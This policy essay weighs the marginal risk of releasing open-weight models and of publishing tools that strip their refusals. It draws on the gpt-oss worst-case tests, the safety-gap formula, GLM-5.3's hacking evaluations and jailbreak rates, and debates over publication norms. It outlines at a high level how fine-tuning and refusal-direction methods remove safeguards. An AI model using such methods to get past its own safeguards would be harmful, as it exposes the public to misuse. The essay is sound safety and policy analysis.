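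The framework leaves the choice of baseline open. An analyst can compare an open model with a web search, a closed model, or a more restricted release of the same model. For a copy of an open model with its refusals removed, the obvious baseline is the original, because it contains the same knowledge and somebody else could remove its refusals too. The copy therefore mainly saves people that work. For the original release, the baseline is whatever was already public, and the analyst should assume that someone will remove the refusals within days.

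Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

### What OpenAI measured before releasing gpt-oss

The fourth step needs evidence, and for years developers of open models mostly offered refusal rates. These describe the model as released, but someone determined to misuse it will use a copy that no longer refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, trained versions of it to be as good as possible at biology or hacking, and compared those versions with models people could already use.

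OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally capable model from scratch. They compared the retrained model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which, in biology, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

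The training raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially, partly because the ordinary version had scored zero on one set of questions by refusing to answer. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally scored higher than the open models, but on most of the tests one of those models already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

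The extra training added almost nothing to the model's hacking ability. The ordinary model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Those scores are good evidence that all the models were weak in 2025, but they can't show which one is more dangerous.

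The researchers concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk without greatly extending what was possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival open models is biased in both directions. OpenAI retrained only its own model, so the rivals' scores are too low and gpt-oss's lead is probably exaggerated. But it used limited training data and simple tools, so a well-funded attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

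### The narrower test of Inkling

Thinking Machines followed a similar plan for its Inkling models in 2026.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling and Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained versions | Some trained to comply, some also trained to excel at biology or hacking | Trained to comply |
| Compared with | Three named open models and o3 | "Existing open-weight models" |
| Outside testers on dangerous subjects | SecureBio, for biology | FAR.AI, for weapons and hacking |
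| Scores published | Yes | No |
| Conclusion | Possibly a small increase in biological risk | No material increase in risk |

Without scores, readers can't tell whether "comparable" means one point ahead of the best open model or ten. A version trained only to comply also shows what the model already knows, whereas OpenAI tried to measure what a skilled attacker could add. For hacking, OpenAI found only a small difference, but a newer model with better general skills might gain more from the training.

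A model can also add risk by being easier to use, which OpenAI's researchers had listed among the gaps in their own study. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would put harmful abilities within reach of more people, and decided that neither would do so to any meaningful extent. The company treats a finding that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient". It expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

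### The safety gap from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each tested one generation of their own models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models of different sizes to see whether removing safeguards matters more as models grow. The researchers, all at FAR.AI, tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, each with and without its safeguards. (They also published their toolkit.)

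Asking a model for real weapons instructions and marking the answers would require a dangerous answer key. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measured two safer things and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on related but harmless questions × share of harmful requests answered

The safety gap is this figure without safeguards minus the figure with them.

On multiple-choice biology questions, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. If both the smallest and the largest model answered 95%, their scores (accuracy multiplied by the share of harmful requests answered) would be about 0.52 and 0.81.

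Nearly all the ordinary Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, because the larger ones had more knowledge but still refused. A developer who tested only those versions would see no increase in danger from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often even with its safeguards in place. Most of the AuditBench checkpoints start from this model. The Qwen models showed the same widening gap.

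The formula probably overstates the danger of small models. Guessing would score 25% on these questions, so a model that knew nothing but answered every request would have a capability of 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, which would inflate all the scores. In some cases, removing the safeguards reduced the model's accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. The researchers tested only two model families, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

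Releasing a stripped model adds little marginal risk if people can already download one that is equally capable, even if the model's safety gap is large. A model with weak safeguards has a small gap because the ordinary version already helps with almost anything, but releasing it can still add a large marginal risk if it is far more capable than anything previously public.

### The baseline keeps rising

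Comparing each release with what is already public can let small increases in dangerous ability add up to a large one. Suppose every developer agrees to publish a model only if it scores at most 3 points more than the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. If the best open model scores 30 today, ten successive releases could raise the top score to 60 without anyone breaking the rule.

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers warned that a series of small steps could carry open models to the "High" level even if no single release made a clear difference. They therefore recommended considering absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. A developer could set a fixed ceiling on risk, or compare each new model with those available on one fixed date.

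A ceiling binds only the developers who accept it. Once one company has published a model above the ceiling, another company that holds back a similar model gives up the benefits of openness and prevents very little harm. The marginal comparison is therefore right for the second company but wrong for a government setting rules for everybody, because the government's relevant alternative is a world in which no company published. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows such hypothetical baselines, but a company defending its own release has little reason to choose one.

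Open models have also improved in larger steps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 (CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2). Within weeks, CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was better, with a score of 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks (CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3). In August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, according to the news report by Baptista and Chen. Testers may have used different settings, but a 22-point difference is large.

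### GLM-5.3

Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

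Z.AI also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but only the training comes with the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.AI released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under an MIT licence, so there were no conditions on use.

Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, published on 29 September, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided in April not to release to the public.

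If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. Even if all the attempts were independent, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. But Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 did much better, with 78.0% on ExploitBench.

Anthropic sells closed models and has an obvious interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous, but others have also found the model unusually strong:

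- **CAISI** published its assessment on 17 September. It rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, as Fasano and colleagues report.
- **Irregular**, a security research firm, found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading ones.
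- **Japan's AI Safety Institute** published its evaluation on 30 October and put the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The safety gap is a poor guide to the risk of releasing GLM-5.3. The model's safeguards were so easy to get round that removing them completely would add little, and most of the additional risk came from publishing the weights at all. A comparison with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 would have shown a clear increase in risk. A comparison with closed models such as Mythos Preview might not have, but the public couldn't use Mythos Preview and Anthropic could monitor the organisations that did.

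The release of GLM-5.3 also means that a company whose model is slightly worse at hacking can now truthfully say that publishing it would add almost nothing to the existing risk.

### How far open models trail

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long open models take to match closed models' hacking ability. Researchers gave both kinds of model the same hacking tests, found the earlier closed model that each open one matched, and counted the months between the two releases. By this measure, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

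The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others meant for experts with a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. The higher figure comes from simulated networks. The one AISI describes in detail has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

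AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks. A model that gets stuck halfway may lack hacking skill or may be bad at long jobs. The networks also have no staff trying to stop the attack, so success in one doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but complied when asked again a few times. The open models were also cheaper, which matters to an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts. A full run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

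AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly shorter. It also cautioned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 very nearly repeated it on the exploit test, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That one case fits AISI's range, but it isn't evidence about biology, which AISI didn't test.

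Defenders can use those months to prepare. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.AI's extra two weeks added little by comparison. Its partners had time to test the model, but organisations that take months to update their software would have gained almost nothing.

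Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little to the risk of automated flaw-finding. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. According to AISI's figures, defenders still have better access, but for a shorter time than before. The second assumption looks more doubtful now that a free model can build exploits by itself.

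### Lambert's objection

A model can do well in tests without causing harm. On 6 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert argued that this weakens the case for banning open models.

The challenge is fair because the framework's fourth step calls for evidence of added harm, and Anthropic's warning rested on simulated tests. If the model had suddenly turned thousands of amateurs into capable attackers, someone would probably have noticed within weeks.

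The absence of attributed attacks is decent evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but weak evidence about smaller, slower or less visible effects. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and a little over a month is short. Attacks are also hard to attribute to an open model, because no provider has logs of the requests and a victim who recovers the malicious code usually can't tell what wrote it.

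Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, and that benefit is just as hard to count. A company that uses the model to find and fix a flaw will rarely announce that it prevented an attack.

### How many stripped models are already public

The risk added by releasing one more model with its safeguards removed depends partly on how many are already available. NPR counted over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The Hub only about doubled in size between September 2024 and July 2026, so its growth can explain only a small part of this tenfold increase.

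Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) covers 8,608 repositories of models with altered safeguards, more than NPR's later figure, presumably because the two counted different things. One altered model may appear in several repositories, compressed to a different degree in each, and a search by name will miss an altered model if its name doesn't mention the change.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models on unsafe requests about subjects such as election disinformation and evading regulations. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. This measures only whether a model will answer, which is half of Dombrowski and colleagues' formula. A small model may answer a question about explosives but get the chemistry wrong. Terrorism researchers have also begun to examine such models, and *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the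 Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, published tests in July 2026.

The number of models with their safeguards removed is a poor measure of risk, because someone with bad intentions needs only one capable model. Six thousand weak models would matter less than a single copy of the strongest open model without its safeguards. A large supply does make it easier for people with little skill to find a version that runs on their own computer, and taking down any one version achieves little when there are many others.

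### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy mainly covers harmful content and uses. It bars, for example, sexual content made without consent and attempts to produce code for breaking into computers. A model isn't obviously in breach just because it refuses nothing, and thousands of such models have stayed on the site.

In an article for *Transformer* on 11 November 2026, Chris Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for attacks, while similar ones stayed up. If the marketing was the reason, the policy is easy to apply, because a moderator can judge a model's page without running the model. But the uploader could repost the same weights with a blander description. The policy's main effect would then be blander model cards, which would also make dangerous models harder for researchers to find.

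Banning every model with weakened refusals would be more consistent but hard to enforce. A moderator would have to test each upload and decide how much refusal is enough. The ban could also cover base models, which refuse very little and which researchers use constantly. It could remove checkpoints like the pairs Fafuła compared, which people need to study what the edits do.

Hugging Face could instead concentrate on strong models and the accounts whose uploads people download most. Sokhansanj found that most downloads came from a small share of uploaders, so action against a few accounts would affect many casual users.

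## Whether withholding removal tools reduces marginal risk

Hugging Face can delete a model whose refusals have been removed only after someone has made and uploaded it. Researchers who study refusals and programmers who write removal tools can act earlier, by choosing what to publish. Withholding their work lowers the risk only if it delays people who would do harm, and only until those people can get it some other way.

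### Four things a publisher can hold back

A researcher can withhold the finding that safeguards are easy to remove, the code from the experiment, an easy-to-use tool built on that code, or model weights with refusals already removed. Withholding each one delays different people. The times below are rough estimates.

| What is withheld | Who is delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Engineers who could use the idea but had not thought of it | Until another group publishes it, probably months |
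| The code | People who can run a program but not write it from a description | Days or weeks for a good engineer, longer for others |
| An easy tool | People with no technical training | Until someone else writes one, perhaps a year or more the first time |
| Stripped weights | People without the skill or computing power to make their own | Until someone else uploads a copy, often days for a popular model |

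Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. Further down the table, the people in that zone have progressively less skill. An easy tool saves an expert an afternoon of work, but it lets someone with little skill do something they could not do before.

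*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that fine-tuning cheaply removed the refusals from Meta's chat models. A second team independently published much the same result that month, so the finding would have been very hard to keep secret.

Akerman, a law firm, pointed out in May 2026 that the research behind one popular removal tool had been public since 2024, and that the tool's contribution was to automate the work so that it needs no specialist knowledge. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of an AI security company says that the work used to require a senior data scientist. The tool has been gaining users since February 2026, more than a year and a half after the research appeared.

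People have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days of their release, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a *CTC Sentinel* article about tests by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism.

Someone who can download a model with its safeguards already removed needs neither the code nor the tool. Hundreds of these stripped models were on the Hugging Face Hub in 2024, before the easy tool became popular, so unskilled people could already get one if they accepted someone else's choice of model. The tool lets them strip models that no one else has stripped, such as an obscure fine-tune or one released that morning.

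### What four groups decided

Lermen and colleagues published the basic idea, the cost and the results. They withheld the weights, the training data and the exact method because they thought the results would be convincing without those details. They wanted to persuade Meta to stop releasing powerful weights, and they accepted that their post might inspire imitators.

The researchers' own account suggests that withholding the weights made little difference. Others had already released versions of Llama 2 trained to help with any request. Those versions refused slightly more often than the unpublished ones but still answered most of the harmful prompts.

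Some readers thought that even this was too much to publish. One had made the same discovery and told nobody, because they thought it wrong to publicise a safety problem without a solution. Another belonged to a team that planned to take its results privately to politicians. Lermen's side replied that somebody had to show that safety training fails in this way before anyone would try to build something more robust.

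Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, went further and described their method in full. In their ethics statement, they acknowledged that it "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards. They argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models, because people already knew that retraining could remove refusals. They thought the risk from misuse was relatively low in 2024 but warned that it could soon become significant.

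That was a reasonable judgement about the finding itself, but it leaves out what others might build on it. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that publishing research without practical tools often leads to further work that makes the knowledge easier to apply, and the popular removal tool is an example. Defenders have also built on the same research, so not all the later effects are harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up study, acknowledges that people could misuse its findings too, but still links to its code. Its stated precautions are to concentrate on analysis, use public test data and stress how crude this kind of control is. None of these limits what others can do with the code. By February 2026, however, anyone who wanted to remove a model's refusals had easier options than adapting an academic experiment.

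FAR.AI published working software in July 2025. Its announcement, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), gives four reasons:

- to demonstrate how fragile safeguards are;
- to let people track how the safety gap changes as models grow;
- to combine removal and measurement in one place, so that different experiments are comparable;
- to encourage stronger safeguards, as a standard set of attacks had done for image classifiers.

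The first reason was already weak, since the announcement cites several earlier demonstrations. Someone has to run the tests to track the gap, but not everyone needs the software. The other two are better reasons for publishing code. If each laboratory writes its own attack, a developer can make a safeguard look strong by testing it against a weak attack, and outsiders will struggle to notice.

The announcement doesn't discuss who besides researchers might use the toolkit. Probably few criminals would choose it, because it is built for researchers, and people who only want a model that never refuses can download one. FAR.AI acknowledges that the toolkit covers only two kinds of attack and comes with small test sets, so a model that withstands it could still fail against other attacks.

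### The case for publishing

Many people who would misuse a removal tool could get what they want from models that have already been stripped, or from ordinary models. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models complied with 17% of the requests when they stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the same requests stated an innocent one. Two stripped models in the sample complied with 89% and 100%.

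Removing the safeguards therefore makes a large difference to someone who asks openly and a smaller one to someone willing to lie. One reader of Lermen and colleagues' post similarly asked whether a model without safeguards was much more dangerous than an ordinary chatbot given a clever pretext. The reply was that a pretext wouldn't work for every request, and that smarter models would detect more of them. If that is right, removal tools will matter more as ordinary safeguards improve, because pretexts will work less often.

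Defenders also need to know what a model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI has the staff to build its own worst-case version of gpt-oss, but a university, small developer or government agency may not. A ready-made toolkit for removing safeguards lets such groups check a company's claims. *Michigan Public* mentions other legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist plots for the police.

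*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a case in which refusals hindered defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the records away from outside companies.

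This is good evidence that defenders need a model they control, but weaker evidence that they need removal tools. Commey doesn't say that anyone had removed GLM-5.2's safeguards, and the ordinary version may well have been enough. There is also no count of how often hosted models refuse such work.

Secrecy can also hide weak safeguards. Lermen and colleagues complained that Meta's Llama 2 paper described the model's safety training at length but did not discuss the possibility that someone would reverse it. A customer or minister who read only that paper could have greatly overestimated the safety of the published weights.

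By 2026 this argument supports publishing a measurement of a particular model better than it supports publishing another general demonstration. Shevlane and Dafoe note that sounding the alarm is redundant when defenders already know about the problem, and everyone who works on open models now knows that refusals can be removed. But they often don't know how well a particular new model resists removal. *Guardrails Under Test* observes that no major laboratory publishing open weights has answered that question for its largest models, so a measurement on one of them would be new information.

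The developer of the popular removal tool makes a different argument, about power. He told *Michigan Public* that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench them permanently. In the *Transformer* article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes him as saying that removal merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

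People who have met many pointless refusals will have some sympathy with this argument, but it applies equally to a model that refuses to discuss a drug's side effects and one that refuses to help make a nerve agent. Most of its appeal comes from cases like the first. A developer could address much of the complaint by fixing the over-refusal and keeping the other refusals, though this would not satisfy someone who objects to companies deciding what models refuse at all.

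### The case for holding back

The main counterargument is that ease and scale matter even when determined people can't be stopped. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that capable criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering the results to everyone without restriction. Many more people have a passing bad intention than have both the intention and the skill to remove safeguards, and a small obstacle may deter some of them.

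*Guardrails Under Test* considers marginal risk in the case of people who radicalise themselves online. It argues that a model can do more than provide information. It can also correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt and treat the project as serious over many weeks, and the article argues that these small pushes add up. This is its response to the usual objection that a search engine would give people the same information. A researcher at a counterterrorism centre who has watched models with their safeguards removed respond to such requests told *Michigan Public* that their cheerful encouragement worried him more than the information did.

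*Guardrails Under Test* also points out that terrorists have historically favoured technologies that are easy to get, cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt. The article takes this list from sceptics who think AI will change terrorism very little, and uses it to argue against them. A stripped model on a private computer has all of these traits, and the article adds that it is hard to detect.

There is little evidence yet of harm from stripped models in particular. *Michigan Public* cites a member of an extremist chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and a user of a crime forum who recommended a removal tool to someone planning scam calls. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the count doesn't separate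 stripped models from ordinary ones, so it can't show how many cases depended on missing safeguards.

Arditi told Stokel-Walker "I honestly feel a bit torn" about whether stripped models belong on Hugging Face. A researcher can doubt that a website should host thousands of finished models and still think it right to publish a finding, so the remark does not imply regret about the 2024 paper.

Much of the disagreement is about how to treat the excuse that someone else will publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers set it aside and ask which choice the whole field ought to make, since a field in which everyone relies on the excuse will publish everything. That seems right for universities and laboratories, which share conferences and reviewers and can enforce a norm. It works less well for removal tools, because some of the people who write them are outside the field. The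 developer of the popular tool is preparing to keep it available even if platforms take stripped models down. Academic restraint would slow the supply of new methods but do almost nothing about the tools already in circulation.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Both sides borrow from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term for this practice.

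Critics of OpenAI used the same comparison to argue for more openness. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news for study. The team published the code, sent the larger model weights to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later. The team argued that criminals could easily build their own model, that defenders need to understand an attack, and that secrecy doesn't provide security. People who publish removal tools now make similar arguments.

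According to Shevlane and Dafoe, disclosing software flaws works well because attackers would probably have found them anyway, the company can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch usually solves the problem completely and reaches most users through automatic updates.

Only the first is clearly true of refusals in open weights. Nobody has a complete fix, since Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. Even a complete fix would protect only later models, not the copies people have already downloaded.

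Users of a flawed web browser want the patch because the flaw lets strangers in, but a person who removes a model's refusals is its user and doesn't want to install stronger ones, so automatic updates would not help even if open models had them.

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a closer comparison from physical security. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which is expensive and inconvenient. Publishing the method warned people about to buy locks but exposed buildings that already used master keys. Similarly, publishing a new removal method warns developers who have yet to release their weights but doesn't help those who already have.

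Attacks on hosted models are much more like ordinary software flaws. After Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, for example, Anthropic could update those safeguards for every user at once. A norm of warning the developer privately before publishing an attack therefore makes sense for hosted models, but for open weights the warning is useful mainly if it arrives before the release.

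### Commey's model of delay

Commey's paper calculates who is delayed when a laboratory keeps a whole AI model on its own computers instead of releasing it. The calculation starts from the observation that people who can't have the model will look for alternatives, such as stealing it, building their own or waiting for a competitor's release.

The paper assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate, λ, per year. The chance that a member of the group still has none after t years is e^(−λt). A release gives the model to everybody at once, so the capability it adds at that point is

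added capability = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. With q set to 1 for everyone, the position after one year is as follows.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Have a substitute after a year | Release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Very long | Almost none | Nearly 1 |

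Commey's main argument against assuming that restriction gains time is that withholding the model delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, who find alternatives faster. But opportunists, who have no alternative, gain nearly a full unit from release, about twice as much as defenders.

This comparison doesn't settle whether to release, because a unit of capability may do far more harm in one group's hands than good in the other's. Commey weights the two separately. The comparison also depends on q. In Commey's main example, the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which changes the gains after a year to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Adversaries would then gain more for roughly the first seven months.

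The rates are illustrative assumptions, and different ones can reverse the result. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Release then adds 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders.

#### Giving defenders a head start

A laboratory can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. This works only if the defenders put their protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ and the head start lasts w years, the chance of success is

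μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)w))

Commey's main example sets μ at 2.5, an average of about five months to deploy. With λ at 0.95, the formula gives these results:

| Length of head start | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% |
| Three months | 42% |
| Six months | 60% |
| One year | 70% |
| No limit | 72% |

Extending the head start beyond a year adds almost nothing, because by then the defenders have usually either finished or lost to the adversaries. For comparison, Z.AI delayed its release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Even a long head start can be nearly useless if defenders are slow and adversaries are quick. With μ (the defenders' rate) at 0.5 and λ (the adversaries' rate) at 4, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time.

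These figures are probably somewhat generous, since the formula ignores leaks from the selected defenders and fixes that turn out not to work.

#### When removable safeguards are still worth having

Commey also compares four policies for a model: keeping it under control, giving defenders a head start, releasing it openly with safeguards, and releasing it openly with almost none. The paper scores them under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards scored best in 43.6% of these, a head start in 31.3%, control in 18.3%, and open release with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on how widely the assumptions vary. With the narrowest ranges, control scored best in 7.7% of the combinations, compared with 32.3% with the widest.

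Release with safeguards does well even on the assumption that sophisticated adversaries can remove them. In the main example, the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%. Safeguards are worth having when the misuse they prevent outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct, even if an expert can remove them.

### Applying the model to removal tools

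Applying Commey's paper to removal tools extends it beyond its subject, and the rates would be very different. Building a substitute for a frontier model might take a year, but a skilled engineer can build a substitute for a removal tool much faster. If the average were one week, only about 1% of engineers would still be without a tool after a month. Withholding the tool would therefore hardly delay a sophisticated adversary or a well-staffed safety team.

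The assumption that opportunists have no substitutes also fails for popular open models. If a stripped copy of a new model appears two weeks after release on average, there is only an 11% chance that unskilled people will still have no copy to download after a month. The assumption is more realistic for models too obscure for anyone to have stripped, and for new safeguards that defeat existing tools.

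An easy-to-use removal tool would also make safeguards less of a deterrent. In Commey's main example, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. If the tool halved that share to 31%, the remaining misuse would rise from 38% to 69% of its unrestrained level, an increase of about four-fifths. Defenders who used the tool would recover some of the usefulness they had lost to refusals. Nobody has measured either effect, and the first probably depends on how many of the people deterred by a refusal would bother to look for a tool.

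These estimates suggest that withholding the first easy-to-use removal tool might have reduced misuse for about a year, mostly among unskilled people. Withholding another one today would achieve very little, since the same people can already use the first or download models made with it.

### Middle courses

A researcher can publish measurements without the code, as Lermen and colleagues did in 2023 and OpenAI did with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Policymakers then learn most of what they need to know, and amateurs get nothing to run. But outsiders have to trust the numbers. A government institute or another laboratory could repeat the test privately and say publicly whether it got the same result, which would largely solve this problem.

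Another option is to share the code or weights only with people the researcher has vetted. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest circulating some tools among scientists and putting extra work into defensive tools that are available to everyone. 2vane did something similar at the Secret Loyalties event by publishing a detector and offering the model-building code on request.

Vetting by individual researchers is often informal. Lermen and colleagues had decided not to give their stripped weights to anyone outside their group, but in the comments, someone who appears to be one of them asked a reader about their background and offered access for an experiment. The reader may have been suitable, but people who don't know the right forum would never get such an offer. A leak would also end the restriction, though it would do little extra harm if the tool has many substitutes.

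Delaying the publication of a removal tool is useful only if someone uses the time. If a model's weights are already public, waiting a month gives the developer no chance to repair it. An extra month before release could change what the developer publishes, which is why *Guardrails Under Test* calls for testing how well a model's safeguards resist removal before its weights are released. Özcan and colleagues propose a broader version, in which developers open their models in stages as they show that each stage is safe.

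Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove, so that removal tools are less effective. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, September 2026) reports that a defence from Carnegie Mellon held one well-known kind of attack to a success rate below 10% in six model families. Casper and colleagues expect that such defences can at best make harmful retraining very laborious. That would still be valuable if most misusers give up easily, and the case for withholding tools depends on the same assumption.

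When developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, a removal tool can't release that knowledge because the model never had it. Casper and colleagues review evidence suggesting that filtering works best for whole scientific fields and less well for simple tendencies such as rudeness. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss failed. Filtering may never suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge.

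Withholding removal tools would matter again if safeguards became stronger. If a developer released a capable model that resisted every existing tool, the first person to defeat its safeguards would have the only working method, and the developer could not fix the copies already in use. A published measurement of how well the method worked would be enough to warn other developers. Releasing an easy-to-use tool would mainly help people who could not have removed the safeguards themselves.
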